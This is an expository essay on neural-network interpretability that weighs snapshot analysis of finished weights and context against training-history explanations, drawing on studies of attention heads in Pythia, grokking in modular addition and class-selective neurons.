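# Explaining the internal states of neural networks through training history and context

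## What a snapshot of a network contains

Interpretability is the area of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network computes internally, whereas ordinary testing records only its outputs. It is needed because engineers write a training procedure, which then sets millions or billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the result as a gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it.

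Most interpretability researchers study what the parts of a finished network do. Others follow a network while it trains, or a language model through a conversation, because they suspect that a snapshot of the finished network leaves something out. Judging whether they are right requires specifying what the snapshot includes, since the word can mean at least three different things.

### A small model and an ambiguous word

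A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Pythia-14m is a very small language model, with roughly 14 million weights, and its developers have published copies of it from many points in its training. Trott uses it in *How a model got its weights* to study how a model comes to separate the senses of an ambiguous word such as "lamb". The word means meat in "She liked the marinated lamb", the example used below, and an animal in "friendly lamb".

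The weights are the numbers stored in the network, and they stay the same from one input to the next. The activations are the numbers that the network computes for a particular input. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token has its own vector (an ordered list of numbers), and every layer adds something to it. Barez and colleagues write the step for layer ℓ, leaving out some rescaling, as

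h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_{ℓ−1} stands for the token vectors from the layer below, Attn for the attention module, and h′_ℓ for the vectors after attention has added its output. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, transforms each token's vector separately. Only attention moves information between tokens, using several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a score for every token so far, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and adds information from those tokens to the current token's vector in those proportions. When Pythia-14m reaches "lamb", a head that assigns the largest share, more than half, to "marinated" carries information about that word into the vector for "lamb". As a result, the same word gets different activations in different sentences.

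Training usually starts from random weights. The network processes a batch of text, and at every position the training program computes a loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. If the text runs "I like my coffee with cream and sugar" and the network gave "sugar" a probability of 0.5, the loss at that point is about 0.69. At a probability of 0.01 it would be about 4.6. Gradient descent then works out how the average loss responds to a small change in each weight, and moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it:

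θ_{s+1} = θ_s − η ∇L_s(θ_s)

In this rule, θ_s is the full set of weights at step s, L_s is the average loss on that step's batch, and η is a small number that sets how far the weights move. Large training runs use refinements of the rule, but in all of them each update starts from the weights the previous update produced. A checkpoint is a saved copy of θ at one step. The context is the tokens available to the model when it computes an activation. For "lamb" in the example, the context is the sentence up to and including that word.

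### Four tools

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property from the activations. For "lamb", the researcher would collect many sentences, label each use as meat or animal, record the vector h at "lamb" in some layer, and fit a logistic regression in which the probability of "meat" is σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe does well on new sentences, the layer carries the information, but the network may not use it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists this as an open problem with probes, because they detect correlations and may miss the variables that causally affect the network's behavior.

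A probe also needs a concept to look for, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes a network hard to interpret neuron by neuron. An SAE instead learns a large dictionary of directions d_1, d_2 and so on, and approximates each activation as h ≈ b + Σ f_i d_i, with almost all coefficients f_i at zero. Researchers then inspect the inputs on which one coefficient is large and try to name what they share, such as cooked food. Barez and colleagues warn that many features found this way may be non-causal or illusory. A crosscoder extends a single dictionary over several layers, models or checkpoints.

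Ablation tests whether a component has a causal role by removing it and measuring what the network loses. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), Trott and a co-author ablated attention heads to study disambiguation. They scored disambiguation by how well the similarity between the model's vectors for a word in two contexts matched people's judgments of how related the two uses were. Removing the heads that attended to the clarifying word lowered the score more than removing other heads did. The effect was fairly large in Pythia-14m and weaker in Pythia-410m, a larger model in the same family that has sixteen times as many heads and, according to Trott, considerable redundancy among them. A small effect therefore does not show that a component has no role, since another may compensate when it is removed.

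Steering adds a vector to the activations, unlike ablation, which removes something from them. It changes h to h + αv, where v is a direction and α is a strength. In the lamb case, v might be the average vector for the meat sentences minus the average for the animal sentences. The test would be whether adding it in "She liked the friendly lamb" pushes the predictions for later words towards food. In a well-known use of steering, researchers found a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse a request. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction can control refusal even if it is only part of how the network represents refusal, or one of several ways it does so.

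### Three things called a snapshot

The narrowest snapshot is a single vector, such as the layer 3 activation at "lamb" in the example sentence. Probes and SAEs work on a larger snapshot, an activation sample, which a researcher collects by running one checkpoint on thousands of sentences and storing the activations. The full snapshot consists of all the final weights and the whole context. Activations don't need to be stored in that case, because anyone who has the weights and the context can compute the activations at every layer and token, and can recompute them after altering the context or ablating a head.

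Many general-sounding criticisms of snapshots apply only to a single vector. A vector cannot be interpreted on its own, but an activation sample makes it informative by showing, for example, that it lies near the vector for "roasted lamb" and far from the one for "friendly lamb". Similarly, one sentence cannot settle what an attention head does. In "She liked the marinated lamb", the clarifying word comes immediately before "lamb", so a head that always attends to the previous word behaves exactly like one that picks out modifiers. *Start Making Sense(s)* distinguished the two by varying the sentences. In both models, some heads favoured the clarifying word beyond a general preference for the preceding token, but only Pythia-410m had heads that continued to do so when that word moved or changed its part of speech. Running more inputs through the same weights is therefore enough to resolve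 the ambiguity, without any earlier checkpoint.

An activation sample is also limited because it shows only correlations on the chosen inputs. With the full snapshot, researchers can intervene on the network and test inputs that nobody had thought of when the sample was drawn up. The full snapshot also contains the earlier messages in a conversation, so it isn't open to the objection that a model's state at the hundredth message makes no sense apart from the ninety-nine before it. That objection is a good one against the single vector.

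A full snapshot of a network contains the result of training but not its history: the data in the order seen, the earlier weights, and the updates. That result may be enough to determine how the network behaves. But Trott complains that research on final checkpoints, including much of Trott's own, reveals little or nothing about how a model arrived at its weights, and this complaint applies to the full snapshot too.

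In practice, nobody can yet read everything that a full snapshot contains. Barez and colleagues note that most methods for tracing circuits (the parts of a network that jointly produce a behaviour) explain the choice of one token, and that behaviour which unfolds over many tokens is still hard to summarise. The training history could therefore help explain the network even if, in principle, the snapshot leaves nothing out.

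### Two time scales

Training and context can each move the vector at "lamb" towards the meat sense. Training changes the weights, so the same sentence produces a different vector at a late checkpoint than at an early one. Within a single checkpoint, replacing "friendly" with "marinated" changes the vector because the context is different. Both are loosely changes over time, and people can confuse them without noticing when they argue about a network's "history".

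Trott reports that every model studied began to disambiguate fairly abruptly around training step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. In layer 3 of Pythia-14m, two of the four heads began attending to the clarifying word at about the same time, while the other two hardly did. *Start Making Sense(s)* reports that changes in certain heads accounted for up to 77% of the variance in changes in disambiguation over training. To test whether this relationship was causal, the researchers repeated the ablations at each checkpoint. Removing the heads made no difference early on, when the model could not yet disambiguate, but impaired disambiguation from then on.

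The weights stay fixed within a context. The network computes new activations for each token, using attention to draw on what it has already computed for earlier tokens. In models like Pythia, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The activations at "lamb" can depend on "marinated", but the vector at "marinated" doesn't change when "lamb" arrives. Saying that a model's internal state changes during a conversation therefore means that its activations differ between earlier and later tokens. A full snapshot includes the activations at every token in the context, but only the final weights from training.

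### Tinbergen's four questions

Biologists have an established way of separating questions about how an organism works now from questions about its past. In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished four questions about a trait, concerning its mechanism, its development in the individual, its function and its evolutionary history. Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen’s four questions*, groups mechanism and function as questions about a single form, and development and evolutionary history as questions about a sequence. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, restate all four questions for AI systems, following an earlier adaptation to machines in general.

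| Question | About an animal's trait | About an AI system | What a full snapshot offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | What is its structure? | What internal mechanism causes the behaviour? | The main thing it addresses |
| Development | How does it develop in individuals? | Through what data, training methods and architecture did the system acquire the behaviour, and how does the behaviour change over its "lifetime"? | Changes within the context, but not training |
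| Function | How have variations in it affected fitness? | What purpose or consequence does it have? | Its present contribution |
| Evolutionary history | What is its ancestry? | What incentives shaped the dominant kinds of model? | Nothing direct |

He and colleagues say that mechanism is already the field's standard focus. Their definition of development covers both training data and in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from its prompt. Development therefore spans two time scales, training and context, and what a full snapshot shows about development differs between them.

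Function is hard to establish from a single snapshot. In *Through Time and Across Traits*, an article on human evolution, Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026) recall Tinbergen's warning that showing a trait aids survival today reveals a pressure that keeps the species from deviating, but whether the same pressure shaped the trait in the past remains speculative. Ablation has the same limit. If removing a head from the finished Pythia-14m worsens disambiguation, the head contributes to disambiguation now, but it may have formed as a plain previous-word head that lowered the loss on all sorts of text. Tinbergen thought the inference from present to past was easier to defend where the environment had stayed constant. For a network, this would mean keeping the data and objective the same throughout training, but developers of chat models change both when they follow general training on text with further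 training on dialogue and human preferences. Ben‐Dor and Barkai compare asking the function question once to taking a still photograph, and recommend asking it again at successive times, which is roughly what ablating the same heads at every checkpoint does.

Taborsky (2014) argues that Tinbergen's scheme has long influenced behavioural biology partly because people misunderstood the purpose of his article. The scheme also fits networks only loosely. Gradient descent favours changes that lower the loss, so within one training run it plays part of the role that selection plays over generations. Even so, separating the four questions is useful, because people who seem to disagree about a trait are often answering different questions about it.

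### Two claims about history

This resolves some of the disagreement over history in interpretability. Any explanation of how Pythia-14m came to disambiguate "lamb" would mention training. People disagree about whether explaining the mechanism, and what the activation at "lamb" represents, also needs history. "Needs" can mean two things here.

The evidential claim is that training history helps researchers find the right explanation, though that explanation may refer only to weights and context. In the lamb study, the heads that changed in step with disambiguation were good candidates, which the researchers then tested by ablation. He and colleagues give another example, in which a language model has to solve a simple cipher. A researcher who remembers that training rewarded the prediction of probable tokens will look for a bias towards such tokens, while one who doesn't might look for an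 abstract cipher-decoding circuit. The evidential claim fails wherever a study of the final weights finds the same mechanism just as easily. In a network as small as Pythia-14m, for example, researchers could ablate every head in turn. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. By that definition, history is useful only to the extent that it improves prediction or control.

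The constitutive claim is stronger. It holds that history is part of the explanation, so an account without it is incomplete even if it describes the weights and activations correctly and all its predictions are correct. Trott leans toward this claim in proposing that training dynamics are central to the kind of thing a language model is, and quotes a 2026 position paper by Biderman and colleagues that treats models as snapshots of processes unfolding in time. Trott's essay also treats causal history as one of several kinds of evidence that support each other, which is closer to the evidential claim. The two claims are easy to confuse, but even many cases in which checkpoints led researchers to the right mechanism would not bear on the constitutive claim. A thought experiment isolates it. Two networks have identical weights and process an identical context, but they reached those weights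 by different routes. All their activations match, and any ablation has the same result in both. Someone who holds the constitutive claim has to maintain that the correct explanations of the two networks still differ, and has to say how.

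## The case that the finished network is enough

The two networks in that thought experiment produce identical outputs, and the case for snapshot analysis starts from that fact. A language model computes its output from its weights θ and its context c, and from nothing else. The training history H helped to set θ, but it has no other route to the output. If y is the next token, then

p(y | θ, c, H) = p(y | θ, c)

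Philosophers and statisticians say that θ and c "screen off" H from y, which means that learning H doesn't change the predictions of anyone who already knows θ and c. Similarly, the sound of a piano chord depends on the tension of the strings, and the order in which the tuner adjusted them makes no further difference. For the equation to hold, θ has to include every stored number that the computation uses, such as the averages that some networks keep for rescaling their activations. The equation still holds when outputs are random. Chat software usually picks the next token by a random draw, but training affects that draw only through the model's probabilities.

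Training history can still be informative. Someone who knows only that a model's training data was mostly legal contracts can predict a good deal about what it will write. History becomes redundant only for someone who has the weights and the context and can work out what follows from them.

Causes inside the finished network are also easier to test than causes in its training history. A researcher who suspects that an attention head disambiguates "lamb" can ablate that head and rerun the sentence in seconds, whereas directly testing the effect of one batch of training text means retraining the network without it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes networks as deterministic functions on which researchers can repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene at any point with arbitrary precision.

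Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic, and falsifiable. Model-level explanations concern the neural network rather than the software around it, and ontic explanations refer to things that really exist in the network rather than convenient fictions. Causal-mechanistic explanations give an unbroken chain of steps from cause to effect. Such an explanation is faithful to a model, on a given set of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer match the activations the model computes. A researcher can check this without knowing anything about training. Ayonrinde and Jaburi class knowledge of a model's training, along with its track record, as an extrinsic reason for believing its predictions, and they want reasons that come from the model's internal workings instead.

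A definition only specifies what kind of explanation one field aims to produce, so it cannot settle whether an explanation without history is complete. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves hold that the best explanation depends partly on what the person asking wants to do with it. A better argument for their approach is that it has worked, at least on small networks.

### Reading an algorithm from finished weights

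In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, where sums wrap round at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The input is two numbers, a and b, followed by an equals sign, where the network gives its answer. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got all the training pairs right, but its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, test accuracy climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking, and Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022.

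Nanda and colleagues examined the finished weights to find out what the network had learned. They took the embedding matrix, the table that turns each number into a vector, and applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 frequencies had substantial size, and the later parts of the network made significant use of just five.

The algorithm they reconstructed adds numbers by adding angles. For a frequency k, let w_k = 2πk/113, so that the number a corresponds to a rotation by w_k·a around a circle. Call this angle A, and call the matching angle for the second number B. The embedding supplies the sine and cosine of each angle. The attention and MLP layers then combine them using the identity

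cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

and the corresponding one for the sine. A rotation starts again after a full turn, so the network needs no separate step for subtracting 113. Finally, the output weights give each candidate answer c a score:

score(c) = Σ_k α_k cos(w_k(a + b − c))

Here α_k is the weight given to frequency k. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer, but a single frequency hardly separates that answer from some wrong ones. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still gets 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost one full turn of 113. At k = 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.99. If the five frequencies the network uses (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and this wrong one about 1.4.

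The network might have been using some other method that left waves in the weights as a by-product, so Nanda and colleagues tested their account in several ways, none of which needed an earlier checkpoint. The formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Of the 512 MLP neurons, 433 closely followed a simple function of a single frequency, and replacing their activations with that function raised the loss by only 3%. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions that carry the five sines and five cosines from the MLP activations raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by guessing uniformly.

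### Explaining grokking backwards

After identifying the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues returned to the checkpoints to study why generalisation came so late and so suddenly. They defined two progress measures, quantities that track a mechanism as it forms. The restricted loss measures how well the network performs using only the components of its scores at the five final frequencies. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after those frequencies are removed. Memorised answers are spread over many frequencies, so removing these five should leave them intact. A rising excluded loss therefore indicates that the network has come to depend on the Fourier algorithm.

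| Phase | Passes through the data | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The network had therefore been building the general algorithm for thousands of passes before its test accuracy jumped. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a training setting that continually shrinks the weights. The Fourier circuit solved the task with smaller weights than memorisation needed, so weight decay favoured it and then removed the memorised solution. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation (pressure towards simpler solutions).

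The order of discovery supports the view that the finished network is enough, because researchers needed the final weights to know which five frequencies to follow. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive progress measures from a completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Sharkey and colleagues use modular addition as an example of a strategy that people understood only in retrospect. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) presents the modular addition work as evidence that mechanistic methods can also explain how networks learn.

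The final weights alone could not have fully explained grokking. Weight decay had removed the memorising components by the end of training, so Nanda and colleagues needed checkpoints from earlier in training to see that those components had mattered. Their measures also did not let anyone predict when test accuracy would jump. They acknowledge that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks on one kind of task.

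### What later work added

Other researchers extended the method to new tasks and architectures. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) applied it to group operations, a family that includes modular addition. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found the Fourier algorithm in a recurrent network, which processes its input one step at a time, and intervened on the weights to confirm that the frequencies mattered for accuracy. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) proposed two measures for modular operations that have no known simple algorithm. The first is how concentrated the weights are on a few frequencies, and the second is how far they favour sines over cosines or the reverse. The first measure tracked grokking well for addition, and the second did so for multiplication.

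It is less clear how many algorithms networks learn for modular addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier findings that networks trained with different settings could learn qualitatively different mechanisms for the same sums. But *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) cites a claim by McCracken and colleagues that MLPs and transformers trained on modular addition all implement one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. That theorem reconstructs a number from its remainders under several divisors. Both views rely on analyses of trained networks, and the disagreement is partly about how abstractly to describe the results.

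Two papers from 2026 connect the final mechanism more closely to its formation. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* traces how training two-layer networks produces an algorithm that combines many frequency components, much like votes, to select the answer. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* found that the wave-like weights of MLPs had largely the right phases (the offsets of the waves) even when heavy label noise kept the networks from generalising. Idealised networks built from those phases reached 95.8% accuracy, compared with 0.40% for the trained networks. This is good evidence that weights can contain much more than behaviour shows. However, the researchers supplied the clean waveform, so the result does not mean that the trained networks already had a working algorithm.

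### The practical case

Developers of leading commercial models rarely publish intermediate checkpoints or training data, so outside researchers often have no history to examine. Anyone with access to the finished model can still use a method that needs nothing else. Similarly, Hofmann and Mäder (2026) point out in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning* that a monitor that reads a checkpoint works on any stored model, while one that depends on history has to run alongside training from the start.

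Oversight also concerns the model in use. One goal that Sharkey and colleagues set for the field is to monitor AI systems for signs of cognition linked to dangerous behaviour. If a deployed model is about to do something harmful, the people responsible need to know what it is computing now. Barez and colleagues likewise say that the model deployed at the end of training is the one that matters, although they also discuss ways to intervene earlier. These arguments are weaker for a company that trains its own models, since it can keep its checkpoints and study them.

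### How much of the context the argument needs

The screening-off equation holds for the whole context, but it generally fails if we replace the context with a single activation. In the addition network, for example, the vector at the equals sign before the attention layer depends only on the sign and its position, so it is the same for 3 + 4 as for 50 + 60. Attention then brings in the two numbers. Nanda and colleagues found that the equals sign put only 0.1% to 0.4% of its attention on itself, and that removing this did not affect performance.

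After that layer, the vector at the equals sign determines the answer, because no more information moves between tokens. In any transformer of this general kind, the final vector at the last token determines the probabilities for the next one. It is not enough to determine a whole reply, because later tokens will attend to the activations at many earlier ones.

In a deployed system, c must also include whatever the assistant retrieves by searching the web, running programs or reading notes saved from earlier conversations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that explanations of a model have limited power to explain a system that combines it with tools or other models, because a feature inside the model may only point to a process elsewhere.

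### Why this mechanism arose

Even with the whole context, the equation describes only what the network will do. Examining the finished addition network reveals which five frequencies it uses, but not why training produced those five. Barez and colleagues also point out that ablating a circuit in the final model cannot show that the circuit's formation caused the ability to develop.

Questions of this kind can have testable answers. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares runs with the same initial weights and data split, and argues that the learning rule determines which solution a network reaches. Barez and colleagues also describe an account by Varma and colleagues in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one, and weight decay favours the more efficient of the two. The account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that generalises stops doing so when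 it is trained further on too little data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi class the account as non-ontic because efficiency is a hypothesised metric, so by their definition it is not a mechanistic explanation. It is still one of the better explanations of why grokking happens. The final weights don't answer such questions, though people who think the finished network is enough can say that they belong to the science of training.

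### What the network will learn next

A network's behaviour is harder to predict when its weights will change again. Adam, a widely used optimiser, and similar methods keep running averages of past gradients and use them to adjust each update. Two copies of a network with the same weights but different averages will respond identically to every prompt, but another training step on the same batch can give them different weights.

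Okanohara (2026), in *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning Part II*, works through a simple example of equal parameters with unequal costs of adaptation. A learner has two parameters, x and z, both starting at 0. It performs an old task perfectly when z = 0 and a new one when x + z = 1, so only x = 1, z = 0 satisfies both. The parameters change according to

dx/dt = u_x / (1 + h),  dz/dt = u_z

where u_x and u_z are the pushes that training applies, and h is a number left over from earlier learning. If cost is the squared push added up over one unit of time, learning the new task without losing any of the old one costs (1 + h)². That is 1 when h = 0 and 4 when h = 1, although the parameters are the same in both cases. With h = 1, the learner could pick up the new task for only 0.8, but it would end at x = 0.2, z = 0.8 and do worse on the old task.

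The example proves that this can happen, but not that it matters much in practice. Okanohara does not derive h from a real optimiser, and in the revised paper he withdraws several stronger claims from earlier versions. The paper also reports a small pilot with RMSProp, an optimiser that stores an average of squared gradients. In all five runs, the size of the gradient predicted progress over the next twenty updates better than a predictor that took this average into account.

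There is also a good reply on behalf of snapshots. The value of h is a fact about the present, so a snapshot that includes the optimiser's state screens off history again:

p(θ_{s+1} | θ_s, h_s, batch, H) = p(θ_{s+1} | θ_s, h_s, batch)

This snapshot is larger than the one that explains outputs, and developers who release a model's weights often leave the optimiser's state out.

In other cases the weights contain the difference, but the activations do not show it. Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, built two simple recurrent networks with different weights but identical activity and outputs, even when the researchers added noise to the input. When training resumed, only one network's loss stalled on a plateau. Such hidden differences did not always reflect past training. When the researchers trained a linear network on task A, then task B, then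 A again, plain gradient descent returned the hidden quantities exactly to their earlier values, whereas adding noise to the training targets made them drift. Someone with the full weights could calculate all of this, but someone observing only the activations would miss it. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) found a more visible difference in networks that behaved alike but kept different internal representations.

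Hofmann and Mäder tested whether history improves predictions of future learning. They trained small networks on sequences of tasks, then measured how quickly a copy of each network learned a new task. Each copy started with a fresh optimiser state, so its weights and the new data determined the result. History could therefore help only by supplying information that their 748 measurements of the current network had missed. Adding a summary of the history made the predictions 21.4% worse, with a 90% interval from 91.9% worse to 8.1% better. But the test used only six training histories, and the researchers estimate that they would have needed at least 195 to detect a 10% improvement reliably.

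In a second experiment, they forecast the final error of 1,560 training runs, each lasting up to 240 passes through the data. After 12 passes, a model that used the run's history had 13.1% lower forecasting error than one that used only the latest measurements. After 48 passes, forecasts from history were no longer distinguishable from assuming that the current validation error (the error on held-out data) would persist. The early advantage is compatible with the screening-off equation, because the equation applies to the full weights, not to a few measurements taken from them. While researchers can read only part of what the weights contain, they may learn something about the rest from the training history.

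## The case that training history is part of the explanation

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, thinks researchers who examine only finished networks are too quick to conclude that a network uses a tidy pattern for whatever purpose they can think of. Her essay *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) compares such explanations to folk tales about how the leopard got its spots. A pattern may instead be vestigial, like the human tailbone, if it was useful early in training but no longer is. It may be a side effect that never had a use. Or it may matter mainly because something else developed from it, as complex eyes developed from simple light sensing.

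Saphra doubts that ablating the pattern would settle whether the network needs it. Ablation gives the rest of the network activations unlike those in training, so it may fail for reasons that have little to do with how it normally works. Her later blog post, *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, describes how this could happen. Suppose some attention heads do useful work early in training, and the network then develops a better method. The old heads still add their output to the token vectors, so other components learn to cancel it. Removing the heads leaves the cancelling signal with nothing to cancel, so performance falls and the heads look essential.

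A defender of snapshot analysis can answer that the final weights contain both the heads and the components that cancel them, so a researcher who traced both would understand what was happening. The example counts against careless ablation more than against snapshots. Saphra's opposite example is harder to answer. Ablation may correctly show that a structure does nothing now, even though the network relied on it to reach its present solution, much as webbing for gliding came before wings. The final weights may contain no trace of that earlier role.

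She proposes only that anyone who analyses a trained model repeat the analysis at several checkpoints and see whether the interpretation still makes sense. She accepts that watching a network train cannot by itself establish causes, and that some claims need no history, such as the claim that a neuron activates when a certain property is present. The prinia in the blog post is an African bird whose egg markings help it tell its own eggs from those of a parasite, the cuckoo finch. Early naturalists took the markings for camouflage. Part of the evidence for this kind of explanation comes from host species that spread to islands without such parasites, where their eggs lost the markings over generations.

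Some of Saphra's examples don't strictly need checkpoints. Words that are close in a sentence's grammatical structure tend to have similar vectors. Researchers have taken this as evidence that language models represent that structure, but the vectors might be similar because such words also tend to occur together, like "football match". Saphra finds the structural explanation more credible for some models because they learn long-distance dependencies more easily when they can build them from short, familiar phrases. A researcher could also test the finished model on sentences in which the grammatically close words rarely occur together, much as Trott and a co-author moved the clarifying word away from "lamb".

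A better example comes from her work on text classifiers. Her co-authors had trained classifiers repeatedly with different random seeds and found that the results fell into clusters that generalised differently. The models in the worse cluster may have been stuck there, or they may just have needed more training to leave it. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it over time, although some others moved to the better one. The researchers could not have learned which was happening by looking at one finished model, though they might have by training it further.

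### From one model to the process that made it

In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), including Saphra, turn this advice about method into a research programme for the whole field. They complain that developers let unwanted behaviour develop in training and then patch it, as film-makers fix mistakes in post-production. For example, when OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", the company added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them. Biderman and colleagues say this made the pictures look more diverse but did not change the underlying bias. They want researchers to ask why a model developed a behaviour as well as why it gave a particular output. An account of the training process would also apply to every model the process produces, while what researchers learn from one set of weights may not apply to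 any other.

They propose to measure progress by three abilities, each harder than the one before:

- Prediction means forecasting a property of a model before its training run ends, and ideally before it begins. Developers can already do this for the loss, using scaling laws, which relate it to a model's size and computing budget.
- Intervention means noticing that a run is going wrong and redirecting it. If a model is on course to memorise private text, for example, its developers could change the data before it does so.
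- Design means choosing the properties first and then constructing a training procedure that reliably produces them. Nobody can yet do this even for a simple target, such as an image generator that draws women in each profession as often as US labour statistics would suggest. Putting women in the training data at the same rate does not achieve it.

Biderman and colleagues add that these abilities are signs of understanding and should not be confused with it. Someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a good recipe by trying thousands, without knowing why the curve fits or the recipe works.

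The argument opens with a tennis ball, whose flight can be predicted from its position, velocity and acceleration together with the laws of motion. The comparison is awkward for anyone who thinks that history is part of the explanation, because once these are known, who threw the ball makes no difference. This is the screening-off argument again, with velocity in the role of the optimiser's state. The comparison does support the search for laws of training, but such laws are different from a record of one network's past.

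Other writers are more interested in the general laws of training than in the record of a particular training run. Lillicrap and Kording, in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), argue that understanding a network means understanding its architecture, objective and learning rule. Simon, Kunin and colleagues, in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), use nearly the same list, with the data added. They point out that nothing on it is hidden, and that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient. But the parts interact in complicated ways, so they look for laws that describe averages and other broad statistics, as physicists do with gases. They call the project learning mechanics and expect it to support mechanistic interpretability as physics supports biology.

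A training recipe of this kind differs from a training history because it doesn't specify the random weights a run starts from or the order in which the data arrives. Nor can anyone learn from it what a particular attention head does. Saphra's vestigial structures belong to the history, because they depend on what happened during a run. Someone could therefore agree entirely with Lillicrap and Kording and still doubt that researchers need checkpoints to explain a given model.

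Saphra sometimes goes further. In a 2025 interview with Quanta Magazine, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she says that people who don't understand where a model came from don't understand why anything in it works. She distinguishes asking how a model works, as most researchers do, from asking why it works that way. Her "why" question is about origins, so an answer that involves history doesn't support the constitutive claim. The evidential claim is more plausible, and three well-known cases test it.

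### Class-selective neurons

A class-selective neuron in an image classifier responds much more strongly to one class, such as cats, than to the others. Researchers usually measure this with an index,

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for all the rest. A neuron that responds equally to everything scores 0, one that responds twice as strongly to cats scores about 0.33, and one that responds only to cats scores 1. Such neurons are easy to name, which made them attractive to anyone hoping to read a network neuron by neuron.

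Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, asked whether networks need to learn them at all. They argued that ablating neurons in a finished network could not answer this, because the rest of the network had learned to work with those neurons. They changed the training loss instead:

loss = classification loss − α × (average SI)

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks from different random seeds at each setting. In ResNet18, a standard image network, α = −1 reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In ResNet20, selectivity could fall by a factor of about 2.5 with no effect on accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2%. A third network, VGG16, lost 0.5% accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 5. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy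 in all three. The researchers also checked that the selectivity had not moved into combinations of neurons, where the index would not detect it.

People have since overstated this result. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that performance improves when researchers prevent these neurons from forming, and Biderman and colleagues write that the neurons damage performance. Both claims hold for only one of the three networks. In the other two, the neurons were largely unnecessary, and suppressing them reduced performance only slightly. Leavitt and Morcos also do not call the neurons vestigial.

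That word comes from Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*. They followed ResNet-50, a larger network with four modules, for 90 epochs, or passes through the training images. Selectivity rose sharply in every module during the first epoch, then fell over the next few epochs in the first three modules. In the last module it stayed high, and the selective neurons there remained important throughout training. The claim about vestiges therefore applies only to the early and intermediate layers.

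Ranadive and colleagues ablated neurons at different points in training, starting with the most selective, and found that this did more harm in early epochs than in later ones, although one of the three modules hardly showed the trend. Ablating neurons at random did even more harm at every epoch. The selective neurons in these layers were therefore more useful early in training than at the end, but never more useful than the average neuron.

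They also used Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to suppress selectivity in these layers, at a high strength (α = −20). Accuracy was much lower if the penalty applied from the start, but hardly changed if it began after one epoch or more. They conclude that early selectivity is critical to successful training, but two other results in the same paper make that conclusion look too strong. With a weak penalty (α = −1), the starting time made little difference. And a network that trained under the strong penalty for its first four epochs caught up by epoch 20 once the researchers lifted it, so a network can end up about as accurate without the early peak in selectivity. Such a large penalty may also disrupt the first epoch in some way unrelated to the loss of selective neurons.

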